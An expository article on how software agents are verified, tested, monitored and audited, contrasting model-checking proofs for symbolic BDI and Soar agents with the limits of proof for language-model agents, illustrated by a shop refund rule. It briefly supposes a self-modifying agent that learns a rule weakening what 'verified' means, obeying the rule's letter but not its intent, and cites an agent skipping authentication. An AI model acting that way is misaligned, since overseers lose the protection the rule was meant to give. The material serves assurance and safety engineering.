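# How language-model agents are tested and audited when their behaviour cannot be formally verified

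## Two kinds of agent and the kinds of assurance they allow

A software agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, picks an action and carries it out to complete a task someone has set. Some agents answer customers and change records in a shop's database. Others write code, book flights or steer robots. Because these actions have effects outside the program, the people who deploy an agent want grounds for confidence that it will meet certain requirements. Engineers call these grounds assurance.

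The assurance available depends on how the agent picks its actions. In a symbolic agent, programmers write the knowledge behind each decision as explicit rules and facts. For many such programs, a computer can carry out formal verification, a mathematical proof that every possible run meets a stated requirement. An LLM agent uses a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, to pick its actions. Nobody has a comparable proof for the open-ended behaviour of an LLM agent. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. Developers and outside evaluators therefore rely on benchmarks (fixed sets of graded tasks), red-teaming (a deliberate search for situations that make the agent misbehave), trials in sandboxes (isolated computing environments),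 monitors that watch the agent at work, and audits.

An online shop might give its refund agent one strict rule, that it must verify a customer's identity before issuing any refund. Researchers' test environments have very similar rules. The retail policy in *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer service, requires the agent to authenticate every user at the start of the conversation, by email address or by name and zip code, even if the user has already supplied a user ID. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), the first of the refund agent's eight written rules is to verify the customer's identity before acting on the order.

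### The loop of an LLM agent

An LLM on its own only turns text into more text. The scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the model, supplies its prompt, tools, memory and permissions. Some writers, including Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, call it a "harness". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and the model working together.

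Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, write down nearly the same procedure as formal transition rules. For the refund agent it goes like this:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, a description of each tool, and the customer's message. The instructions include the sentence "Never issue a refund before you have verified the customer's identity."
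2. The model processes the prompt and produces output. This is either a reply to the customer or a request for a tool call, such as `lookup_order` with an order number as its argument.
3. If the output requests a tool call, the scaffold extracts the tool's name and arguments and runs the tool.
4. The scaffold appends the tool's result to the prompt.
5. The model processes the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the output contains no tool call. That output goes to the customer.

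Only step 3 changes the shop's database. However much the model reasons about a refund, no money moves until the scaffold runs `process_refund`. The prompt keeps growing, and every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. Bolin explains that Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it nears the limit. Late in a long run, the model may therefore be working from a condensed account of what happened earlier.

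Two runs on the same request can differ, mainly because of sampling. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

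Even at temperature 0, a model usually does not give identical answers to identical requests in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces the remaining variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they calculate, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which of two closely matched tokens the model picks. The company sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on batch size, the model produced 1,000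 identical answers, though more slowly. This fix covers only identical prompts, so a customer who words the request differently may still get a different answer.

Small differences matter more in an agent than in a single answer, because each output becomes part of the next prompt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. Repeated runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Results still varied at temperature 0.

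Some of this variation reaches the agent's actions. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models of the 2024–25 generation attempt each of 19 tasks ten times, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. The sequences of tools in two runs had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments were less similar (0.69), and the final replies matched word for word in under 5% of comparisons. With an average sequence similarity of 0.87, some runs could still break a rule about the order of two calls by skipping or swapping a step. Runs were also correct more often where the sequence repeated closely (90.2%, against 61.2% elsewhere).

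### Symbolic agents: BDI and Soar

BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions. The terms are psychological, but they name data structures. A belief is a stored statement, such as `verified(ann)`. A desire, or goal, is a statement the agent should make true or a task it should perform. An intention is a plan the agent has adopted and is part-way through.

Dennis and Farwer, in *Gwendolen*, define a small BDI language for agents whose programs a computer can check by exploring all their reachable states, a technique known as model checking. Each plan has a trigger, a guard (a condition on the agent's current beliefs and goals) and a list of steps. The agent runs through a fixed cycle of six stages: it selects an intention, collects the plans whose triggers and guards match, chooses one of them (by default the first in the list), carries out the next step, takes in new perceptions, and reads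 its messages. In slightly simplified notation, the core of a refund agent needs three plans, with C for the customer and O for the order:

```
+request(C, O) : ~ verified(C)                 <- verify_identity(C)
+request(C, O) : verified(C)                   <- process_refund(O)
+verified(C)   : verified(C) and request(C, O) <- process_refund(O)
```

The plus sign marks a new belief, and the tilde means the agent lacks the belief. When a request arrives from an unverified customer, the agent calls the identity service. If the service confirms the identity, `verified(C)` enters the agent's beliefs and triggers the third plan. The step `process_refund` occurs in two plans, and the guard of each requires `verified(C)`.

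Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, organises decisions differently. It is a symbolic cognitive architecture, a fixed program for building agents to which developers add knowledge as rules. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes its basic unit of action as the operator, which may be internal, like adding two numbers, or external, like moving a robot. In each cycle, Soar first places new input in working memory, its store of current facts and goals. Rules that match the contents of working memory then fire in parallel. Some propose operators, and others attach preferences to the proposals ("better than", "reject"). When no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Further rules apply it, and Soar sends any resulting commands to the outside world.

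In a Soar refund agent, one rule could propose `process_refund` for every open request, and another could reject that proposal unless working memory holds a record of a successful identity check. If the rules propose nothing, or their preferences do not settle the choice, Soar reaches what Laird calls an impasse. It then opens a subproblem and works on the missing decision with the same cycle. Soar can store the result as a new rule, so its rule set may grow while it runs.

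In both symbolic versions, a programmer can identify the line that permits or blocks the refund. In the LLM version, the rule is an English sentence in the prompt, and the model's billions of numerical weights determine how that sentence affects the next tool call.

### Traces, properties and specifications

Applying the same rule to programs this different requires a common way to describe them, and the trace provides one. A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's observations and actions in one run. *AgentLTL* (2026) defines it for tool-using agents as a finite sequence of calls $\tau = \langle c_0, \dots, c_{n-1} \rangle$, where each call $c_i$ consists of a tool name, its arguments, the result, and the position $i$. Anthropic uses the word for a fuller record that also includes the model's reasoning. The calls and the replies to the customer are enough to check the refund rule.

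A property is a precise statement that each trace either satisfies or violates. Logicians write $\tau \models \varphi$ when the trace $\tau$ satisfies the property $\varphi$. A specification is the set of properties that a system must satisfy. The eight rules in *trajectory-judge* are a specification in plain English, and some are closer to being properties than others. "Verify before acting on the order" is easy to turn into a property. The last rule requires the agent to assert only what its observations support, and someone has to read and interpret the reply to apply it. Until people agree on a procedure for doing this, the rule does not cleanly separate traces that satisfy it from traces that violate it.

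Rules about order have a standard notation, linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a version for finite traces. It starts from simple statements that are true or false at each position of a trace. Here two are enough: *refund* is true where the agent calls `process_refund`, and *verified* is true where it calls `verify_identity` and the result is a match. Temporal operators then combine them:

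- $G\,p$ ("globally"): $p$ is true at every position from here on.
- $F\,p$ ("eventually"): $p$ is true at this position or some later one.
- $p\;U\;q$ ("until"): $q$ is true at this position or some later one, and $p$ is true at every position before that.

The refund rule uses a fourth operator, weak until, which one can build from these: $p\;W\;q$ is short for $(p\;U\;q) \lor G\,p$. The rule is

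$$\neg \textit{refund}\;\;W\;\;\textit{verified}$$

The formula means that the agent issues no refund until it verifies the customer, and no refund at all if it never does. Three short traces show which runs satisfy the formula and which violate it.

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | look up order | verify identity: match | refund | reply | obeyed |
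| B | look up order | refund | verify identity: match | reply | broken |
| C | look up order | verify identity: no match | reply | | obeyed |

Traces A and B contain the same four actions in a different order and leave the shop's database in the same state, with one refund paid to one genuine customer. Inspecting the database afterwards, or checking that both calls occurred, would not distinguish them. Trace C shows why the rule needs the weak form of *until*. The ordinary form requires *verified* to become true at some point, so an agent that correctly turned an impostor away would break the rule.

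Kamath and colleagues report a run with the same fault as trace B. A simulated customer, Sofia Li, asked to return a digital camera. The agent fetched and disclosed the order's details without first authenticating her, although the test policy required authentication before any task.

The formula is only as good as the definitions of its terms. If *verified* meant only that the agent had called `verify_identity`, a refund issued straight after a failed check would satisfy the formula. Kamath and colleagues' formal authentication rule requires that the lookup found a user, that the order exists, and that this user owns it. After one successful check, the formula places no further limit on the run. This is fine if each conversation has a single customer, as the *$\tau^2$-Bench* policy requires, but if a second person could take over the chat, the rule would have to name the customer. Even a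 careful definition relies on the identity service, which may misidentify the person typing.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

The refund rule is a safety property, which means it states that something bad never happens. Xiao and colleagues give the exact criterion that every trace violating such a property has a beginning that no continuation can repair. Trace B violates the rule at position 1, and the formula stays false whatever the agent does afterwards, even if it verifies the customer.

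A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that every verified customer who is entitled to a refund gets one:

$$G(\textit{entitled} \to F\,\textit{refund})$$

If the requirement is only that an entitled customer eventually receives a refund, no unfinished session can violate it, because the agent could still pay. An observer who sees the customer waiting can conclude only that the requirement has not yet been met. On finite traces, the agent has failed if the refund has not come by the end of the session. Adding a deadline, such as ten actions, turns the requirement into a safety property, because once the agent takes an eleventh action without having paid, nothing later can undo the violation.

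A specification normally needs both. An agent that never calls `process_refund` obeys the refund rule but never refunds customers who are entitled to their money. The two must also be consistent. If *entitled* covered customers who cannot prove who they are, no agent could satisfy both formulas for those customers, and the fault would lie with the specification.

### Verification, testing, monitoring and audit

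People can check an agent for a given property in several ways, and they often confuse the terms for them. The methods differ mainly in which runs they cover.

- Verification covers all runs. It proves that every trace the system can produce satisfies the property, so that no customer, tool result or order of events leads to an early refund. The proof often concerns a mathematical model of the system, in which case "all runs" means all runs of the model.
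- Testing covers some runs. The tester picks cases, runs the agent on them and checks the traces. If a hundred simulated customers produce no early refund, that is a fact about a hundred runs, and any statement about the next customer is an inference. Benchmarks and red-teaming are both forms of testing, with different ways of choosing the cases.
- Monitoring covers the present run. A monitor has the trace so far and perhaps the action that the model has just requested. It can block `process_refund` when no successful identity check comes before it.
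- An audit is a judgement on evidence. People examine the system against stated criteria, record a conclusion and answer for it. Their evidence may include proofs, test results, monitors' logs and the list of who can change the prompt. An auditor could fail the refund agent although it passed every test, for instance because none of the simulated customers ever gave a false name.

The same formula can serve more than one of these purposes. Xiao and colleagues compile each rule into a small checking program and use it both to block calls in a live session and to grade recorded traces afterwards.

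The literature uses these terms more loosely than this list does. Dantas and colleagues count any check of whether an agent's plan satisfies a property as verification, whether it happens before, during or after execution, so their definition includes monitoring. They also use "safety property" for temporal formulas in general, including some that the stricter definition would class as liveness. When a developer calls an LLM agent "verified", it helps to know whether the claim covers every possible run or means that each run is checked as it happens.

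## What a proof about a symbolic agent establishes

When an agent's decisions come from explicit plans, "verified" can have its strongest meaning, a claim about every possible run. The MCAPL framework (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages) is one of the few tools that can verify BDI agents in this sense. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a toolkit for writing interpreters, the programs that carry out BDI code step by step, together with a checker called AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for ordinary Java programs. The refund agent's three plans are written in Gwendolen, which has an interpreter built with this toolkit.

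### How AJPF checks a program

Most model checkers need a model that someone has written to stand in for the real system. AJPF is a program model checker, which means that it works on the agent's own code as the interpreter runs it. Nobody has to write a separate model and get it right. The result is also worth more to a certification authority, because it concerns the software that the owner will deploy. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, explain the machinery, which works roughly like this:

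1. AJPF picks out the basic statements in the property, such as "the agent believes Ann is verified". It also builds an automaton, a small state machine, that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property.
2. Java PathFinder runs the interpreter on a special virtual machine that can save a point in the run and return to it. Wherever the run could continue in several ways, for example because the environment supplies an input at random, it tries each of them.
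3. Java PathFinder numbers every state it reaches, and AJPF records which of the basic statements are true there. This produces a graph of states and transitions.
4. AJPF searches the graph for a path that the automaton accepts. Any such path is a counterexample, which the developer can read as a trace. If the search ends without finding one, every run satisfies the property.

The checker's search can end only if the number of distinct states is finite. A single run may still go on forever, provided it keeps returning to states the checker has already visited.

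AJPF's properties combine the temporal operators with others that refer to the agent's data structures. Because G stands for goals in this language, its designers write $\Box$ for "globally" and $\Diamond$ for "eventually". For an agent $a$ and a plain statement $f$:

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{B}_a f$ (belief) | $f$ follows from the agent's current beliefs |
| $\mathbf{G}_a f$ (goal) | $f$ is one of the agent's goals |
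| $\mathbf{I}_a f$ (intention) | $f$ is one of its goals and it has selected a plan for it |
| $\mathbf{A}_a f$ (action) | the last action that changed the environment was $f$, and this agent performed it |
| $\mathbf{P}(f)$ (percept) | $f$ holds in the simulated environment |

With these a developer can ask why an agent acted as well as what it did. For a rescue robot, one might require that whenever it believes it has found a trapped person, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them:

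$$\Box(\mathbf{B}\,\textit{found} \to \Diamond(\mathbf{B}\,\textit{free} \lor \mathbf{I}\,\textit{make\_free}))$$

The language does not allow a temporal operator inside a belief, so it cannot express "the agent believes the customer will eventually pay". It also has no true quantifiers, so a statement about every customer is shorthand for a list that names each one.

### A missing condition in the refund agent

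Suppose the shop adds a fourth plan to its refund agent, for goods that arrive broken:

```
+damaged(O) : request(C, O) <- process_refund(O)
```

The programmer has forgotten to put `verified(C)` in the guard. To check the program for one customer, Ann, and one order, the developer first lists the inputs the agent can receive. There are three yes/no inputs: whether Ann has requested a refund, whether the order is damaged, and whether the identity service has confirmed who she is. These have $2^3 = 8$ combinations, and the simulated environment may supply any of them at any step.

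The refund rule said that no refund occurs until verification does. AJPF has no "weak until" operator, but until and negation are enough to express the rule:

$$\neg\big(\neg\mathbf{B}\,\textit{verified}\;\;U\;\;(\mathbf{A}\,\textit{refund} \land \neg\mathbf{B}\,\textit{verified})\big)$$

In words, there is no run in which the agent lacks the belief that Ann is verified right up to a moment at which it has paid her. The checker finds such a run in two steps:

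1. The environment supplies the request and nothing else. The first plan applies, and the agent calls `verify_identity`.
2. The environment supplies the request and the damage report, still without a confirmation. The new belief `damaged` triggers the fourth plan, whose guard asks only for a request, and the agent calls `process_refund`.

A tester could easily miss this by trying a damaged order with a genuine customer and then an ordinary order with an impostor, because the agent would behave correctly both times. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives a smaller example of a robot with one plan to stop for obstacles and another to follow a path. Its two possible beliefs, that there is an obstacle and that there is a path, give four cases. If the programmer has ranked the plans wrongly, the robot drives on when it perceives both. According to Dennis, the mistakes this method catches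 are typically about several things happening at once.

Once the programmer adds `verified(C)` to the guard, the search finds no violation in conversations of any length. Ten steps allow more than a billion input sequences ($8^{10}$), but these pass through far fewer distinct states, and the checker needs to explore each state only once.

The repaired program still has a serious fault, because it can pay the same refund twice. If the request and the confirmation arrive in the same step, each is a new belief that triggers a plan, and both plans end in `process_refund`. Neither payment breaks the refund rule, since Ann is verified, so the proof still succeeds. AJPF would find the double payment if someone wrote a property forbidding it.

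### From what happens to what the agent believes

The formula above refers to `verified`, which is an entry in the program's memory. Whether the person typing is really Ann does not come into it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, made this restriction the basis of their method. The usual way to state a safety requirement is that nothing bad ever happens:

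$$\Box\,\neg\textit{bad}$$

They propose to check this instead:

$$\Box\,\mathbf{B}_{agent}\,\neg\textit{bad}$$

The paper glosses the second formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but read literally, the formula requires the agent to believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no information would satisfy the gloss but not the formula. For refunds, the shop wants the rule "the agent pays only someone it believes to be verified", because an agent that never checks anybody would obey the weaker rule "the agent never pays someone it believes to be an impostor".

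The proof covers what the agent chooses given its beliefs, because a proof about the world would need a model of the world. A model of roads, weather or customers detailed enough to be accurate is usually too complicated to check. Simplifying it means adding assumptions deep in the model's code, where the people relying on the proof are unlikely to find them. The agent's choices are easier to check because they are finite and its code is available. Dennis and colleagues also argue that the most important thing to establish about such a system is that it never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. In many of their applications the agent replaces a human pilot or operator, and the question is whether it would decide as that person would, given the same information.

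An agent with false beliefs can do a great deal of harm while satisfying the formula. If a thief has Ann's password and the identity service reports a match, the agent believes Ann is verified and sends the thief her money. The proof remains valid even though the shop has lost the money. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover the system's decisions but not its external effects. After such a loss, the proof still lets the shop rule out the decision program, at least for this rule, and look at the identity service.

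To say something about the world, one has to add assumptions and reason from them. If the checker has shown that the agent satisfies $\varphi$, and the environment satisfies $\psi$, then anything that follows logically from the two together is also true of the whole system:

$$(\psi \land \varphi) \Rightarrow \xi$$

The 2013 study illustrates this with a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proved $\varphi$, that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares. The assumptions $\psi$ are that the robot's sensors report a person exactly when one is in the same square, that the robot is always in the square where it believes itself to be, and that the person doesn't move. An automatic logic prover then derived $\xi$, that the robot eventually finds the person, from $\varphi$ and $\psi$. The proof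 fails without the last assumption, because the robot and a moving person could keep missing each other.

In the shop, the corresponding assumption is that the identity service reports a match only when the person typing owns the account. Logic cannot establish this, because it depends on how customers guard their passwords, so at most someone could give an error rate.

### Satellites and cruise control

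The grid was a demonstration. Dennis and colleagues also checked control software for satellites flying in formation, which a separate project had developed without verification in mind. In this software, one component turns continuous measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into discrete beliefs, such as "this thruster is broken". The researchers read that component's code to find out which beliefs could ever reach the decision-making agent, and had the environment supply combinations of them at random after each action. They ran the checks on a dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory. Some of the results were:

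| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite eventually believes it is holding its position (no thruster faults) | 33 | 10 s |
| It eventually believes this, or believes a thruster is broken (any of three may fail) | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| It eventually believes it is holding its position (one thruster may fail, always repairably) | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The leader eventually believes that four satellites are in a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
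| The leader never believes it has given two satellites the same position | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Whenever the leader believes the satellites are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Every result except the rule about duplicate positions depends on stated assumptions, for example that the navigation software always delivers a plan and that the plan works when carried out. Verification time does not rise in proportion to the number of states, because some states require much more logical reasoning than others.

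The team had already tested this software in simulation and on physical satellite hardware, but model checking still found situations for which the agent had no suitable plan. In one, the agent had already aborted a manoeuvre when it received a report of another broken thruster. In another, a thruster that the agent had fixed was reporting a fault again. The developers added plans for both. Both cases depend on unlucky timing, and an exhaustive search checks rare cases as thoroughly as common ones.

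The third case was a cruise control for cars, and here a second proof covered part of the physical world. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software and motion, to show that cars on a motorway never collide if each one accelerates only when it is a safe distance behind the car in front. Their result holds for any number of cars and lanes. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent with additional aims, such as driving at the speed limit and returning to the left lane after overtaking. They then proved that it still obeys the condition on which the collision proof depends:

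$$\Box(\mathbf{A}_{car}\,\textit{accelerate} \to \mathbf{B}_{car}\,\textit{safe})$$

They proved similar properties for changing lanes. The remaining assumption is that the car computes *safe* correctly from accurate measurements. This gap is much smaller than the one in the refund example, where nobody has a theory that describes impostors as well as physics describes braking.

### Growth of the state space

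In the satellite example, the work grew quickly once faults were allowed. Letting any of three thrusters fail raised the number of states from 33 to 16,609. For the property with repairable faults, the researchers could let only one thruster fail, because stating the conditions for the other two made the automaton too large to build in reasonable time.

This is because the environment can supply $2^n$ combinations of $n$ yes/no inputs at each step, so ten inputs give 1,024 combinations and twenty give over a million. Naming individual customers and orders adds inputs. With two customers and two orders, the refund agent has four possible requests, two possible confirmations and two possible damage reports. Those eight inputs give 256 combinations, compared with eight combinations for one customer and one order. Researchers call this growth state-space explosion. Running real code makes the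 problem worse, and Dennis and colleagues report that AJPF typically needs minutes, hours or, in extreme cases, days.

One remedy is to exclude combinations of inputs that should never occur. Dennis describes a check of the cruise control that explored 4,906 states and took just over 32 minutes when any inputs could arrive together. The researchers then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. With those assumptions, the same check explored 1,677 states and took about eight minutes.

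This saving makes the proof depend on how drivers behave. To see what happens when the assumption is wrong, the researchers removed the part of the program that overrode a driver who accelerated unsafely. The altered program violated the property when inputs were unrestricted, but still satisfied it under the assumption about drivers. They then ran it in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at will. A monitor, generated from the same description of the environment that the proof had used, detected the broken assumption and raised a warning. The monitor is a sensible safeguard, but the warning comes only once the car is already in a situation the proof does not cover, and someone still has to decide what the car should do then.

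A second remedy is to export the graph of states to another model checker. AJPF normally rebuilds the graph for each property, which is the slow part. Exporting it lets the developer build it once and check many properties with SPIN, a fast and mature tool. This also reduces reliance on AJPF's own search algorithm, which its developers admit they are less sure is correct. The developer can also export the graph to PRISM, which handles probabilities, to calculate, for example, how likely a robot is to drop a table leg while handing it to a person.

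Developers can also prove things about each part of a system separately. Dennis describes vehicles that join a platoon, a line of cars following a human-driven leader. The researchers used AJPF to prove that a car never starts to join unless it believes the leader has confirmed. They used Uppaal, a model checker that handles time, to prove that by the time a car receives the leader's agreement, a car in the platoon has increased its distance from the car in front to make room. Each proof used a simplified version of what the other covered, and the researchers proved separately that the results could be combined. The connections between parts need care. For a search-and-rescue rover, the written contract for one component covered any set of locations, while the AJPF proof covered only the specific locations in the test environment.

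### Proof by deduction

Theorem proving avoids enumerating states. For the repaired refund agent, the proof is a short induction on the length of the run. At the start, the agent has paid nobody. At each later step, it can call `process_refund` only from a plan whose guard requires `verified(C)`, so it must have held that belief when it chose the plan. Therefore the agent never refunds a customer before it believes that customer is verified. The proof holds for any number of customers.

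A rigorous proof has to define exactly what "choosing a plan" and "calling an action" mean in the language. Alexander Birch Jensen and colleagues have used Isabelle to formalise GOAL, another BDI language, along with a logic for proving properties of GOAL programs. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof that a person has written or guided. Dennis and colleagues instead chose model checking for MCAPL because theorem proving is usually only partly automatic and tends to need experts, which often makes it very labour-intensive.

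### Soar in a model checker

BDI languages suit this kind of work because their designers usually define precisely what each step of a program does. Soar is a larger system, with parallel rules, preferences and impasses. In 1992 Brian Milnes and colleagues, including Soar's creators, specified the architecture in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. This specification defines how Soar treats any set of rules, but showing that a particular agent's rules are safe requires separate work.

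*Formal Assurance for Cognitive Architecture Based Autonomous Agent* translates a Soar agent into Uppaal. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) trace their work to an automatic translator of this kind from 2018. Its test case was a copilot of 15 Soar rules that assists a human pilot during takeoff, including when an engine fails. The critical quantity is V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still remain on the runway.

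Uppaal works on timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. The translator turned each Soar rule into a small automaton with two locations, Start and Run. The rule's conditions became the guard on the transition between them, and its actions became changes to variables. A scheduler repeatedly signalled the automata to fire and checked whether the agent had reached its goal. The researchers had to add a simple model of how airspeed increases, since the copilot's rules respond to airspeed.

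The proofs show that the copilot agent announces "airspeed alive" once the aircraft reaches 80 knots, and that every possible run eventually leads to this call and to the call to rotate, which tells the pilot to lift the nose. For the version with an engine failure, they show that the agent responds correctly when the takeoff has to be abandoned.

The first attempts stopped with an error. Soar reaches an impasse when nothing changes in working memory, so the developers had made the copilot increment a counter while it waited. Uppaal showed that the counter could exceed its permitted range if no event arrived. This had not happened in the flight simulator because an event had always arrived before the counter reached its limit.

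The translator covered only two of Soar's twelve kinds of preference and left out arithmetic in a rule's actions, so the proofs apply only to agents written within that subset of Soar. *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* takes a similar approach to ACT-R, a cognitive architecture designed to model human thought. It too translates models into timed automata, and it reports experiments on how well the analysis scales.

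### When the translation is wrong

When an agent is translated for model checking, the proof is about the translation, which is a separate program from the original agent. In their 2021 study, Bhattacharyya and colleagues translated a Soar copilot for an air taxi into the language of another model checker, nuXmv. The copilot compares three position sensors, warns the pilot when one seems unreliable, and leaves the final decision to the pilot. The researchers ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on an aborted landing.

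The whole process uncovered nine errors. Five were in the agent's design. For example, one rule covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle went past its maximum. Two were in the stated requirements, one for the agent and one for the human operator. The other two were in the translation.

One of the translation problems involved variable types. Soar does not require programmers to declare whether a variable holds a whole number, a fraction or a word, so the translator has to work it out. It got some types wrong, and after one such mistake the checker reported that it had proved properties that should have failed. The researchers noticed because the proofs succeeded immediately. Asking the checker to prove a property known to be false would also have exposed the problem, and is a simple precaution to take before believing its other answers.

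Requirements can also change when they are translated into formal properties. The study's original requirement was that the active sensor stays the same unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable sensor is available. The property that the researchers checked in nuXmv covered the pilot's agreement but not the reliability of the replacement. The agent never checked the replacement, and the researchers found this fault when they compared the original requirement with the property.

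The environment model raised a similar difficulty. Without a description of the aircraft's behaviour, nuXmv produced counterexamples in which the altitude stayed at zero at full throttle, or faulty sensors returned to normal before the copilot had diagnosed them. The first case is absurd for a working aircraft, but the second looks like an ordinary intermittent fault, so a model that rules it out may exclude something that happens in flight.

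Program model checking has the advantage of checking the agent's actual program rather than a hand-built or translated model of it. The result still depends on the interpreter, the checker and the simulated environment being correct.

### Rules learned after the proof

All of these proofs concern a fixed program, but a Soar agent can add rules while it runs, and a proof about 15 rules does not cover a sixteenth. For example, the shop's Soar agent might be unable to verify a customer because the identity service is down. To resolve the impasse, it might conclude that a matching card number is enough and store a rule that records the customer as verified on that basis. From then on, the agent may comply with the refund rule as written, even though *verified* no longer means what the shop intended.

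The most direct response to a change in the program is to run the proof again. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis reports a step in this direction. The team gave their Soar agent a function that learns how early a pilot likes to be warned about a doubtful sensor, then proved each requirement for the resulting system. This agent learns a threshold, which is easier to bound than a new rule. An agent that writes its own rules while customers wait would need each rule checked before it takes effect, and a check that takes an hour, as some of the satellite proofs did, would be too slow.

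## Why the same proof cannot be given for a language-model agent

The proofs about BDI and Soar agents depended on four things, and the usual argument that nobody can give the same proof for an LLM agent is that all four are missing:

1. A proof needs a formal statement of the requirement, and "be helpful and harmless" has none.
2. It needs a description of the system in terms that the requirement can use, whereas an LLM's decisions come from billions of unlabelled numbers.
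3. A computer must be able to finish the check in a reasonable time.
4. A proof needs a model of whatever the agent deals with, including customers, web pages and tools.

Together these premises make a strong case that no one can prove an agent behaves well in general. They make a weaker case against proving something as narrow as the refund rule, and that case depends mostly on the third premise.

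### Stating the requirement

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for proofs about AI systems but acknowledges that broad requirements are hard to formalise. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so a formal statement would need a very detailed model of the world. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well in normal conditions but no longer do so once a system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

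Many useful requirements are much narrower than general helpfulness. The refund rule, for example, can be written in one line of temporal logic and mentions only tool calls. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people can sometimes formalise a requirement for a whole system when they cannot do so for its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of recognising a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to write down. The lack of a formal statement therefore rules out a proof of general helpfulness, but not a proof of the refund rule.

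### Describing the system

An LLM's weights are a fully defined program. They are fixed numbers that a computer combines by known arithmetic, so any statement about which output follows which input is either true or false. Suppose for the moment that the software always takes the most likely token, so that each text has one output. The refund rule then becomes a statement about every text $x$ that the scaffold could pass to the model:

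$$\forall x:\; \neg\,\textit{checked}(x) \to \textit{output}(x) \neq \textit{refund}$$

Here *checked* means that the text contains a successful result from the identity service. If the scaffold marks tool results in a way customers cannot imitate, a short program can evaluate both halves of the formula. If the formula is true, an induction like the one for the symbolic agent shows that no session contains an early refund.

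The proof about the BDI agent was short because it could refer to `verified(C)` in the plans' guards. No part of an LLM's weights is labelled "believes the customer is verified", so a proof would have to follow the arithmetic through the whole network. The weaker guarantee about what an agent does given its beliefs is unavailable for the same reason, since it refers to a named entry in memory.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make one of the boldest cases for proof in *Provably safe systems*, yet they concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". They hope to use mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a network compute. AI tools would use it to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code, which people would then verify and deploy instead of the network.

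Random sampling is also a problem, because the last step of an LLM gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens before it draws one, any output is possible after any text, including a refund call. The formula is then false however well the developer has trained the model, and the most anyone could prove is that an early refund is very unlikely.

### How large a network a computer can check

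Most work on verifying neural networks concerns ReLU networks. Each node in such a network adds up the values from the previous layer, multiplied by its weights, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

The usual question is whether any input within given limits leads to an output that the property forbids. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that this question is NP-complete. No known method solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

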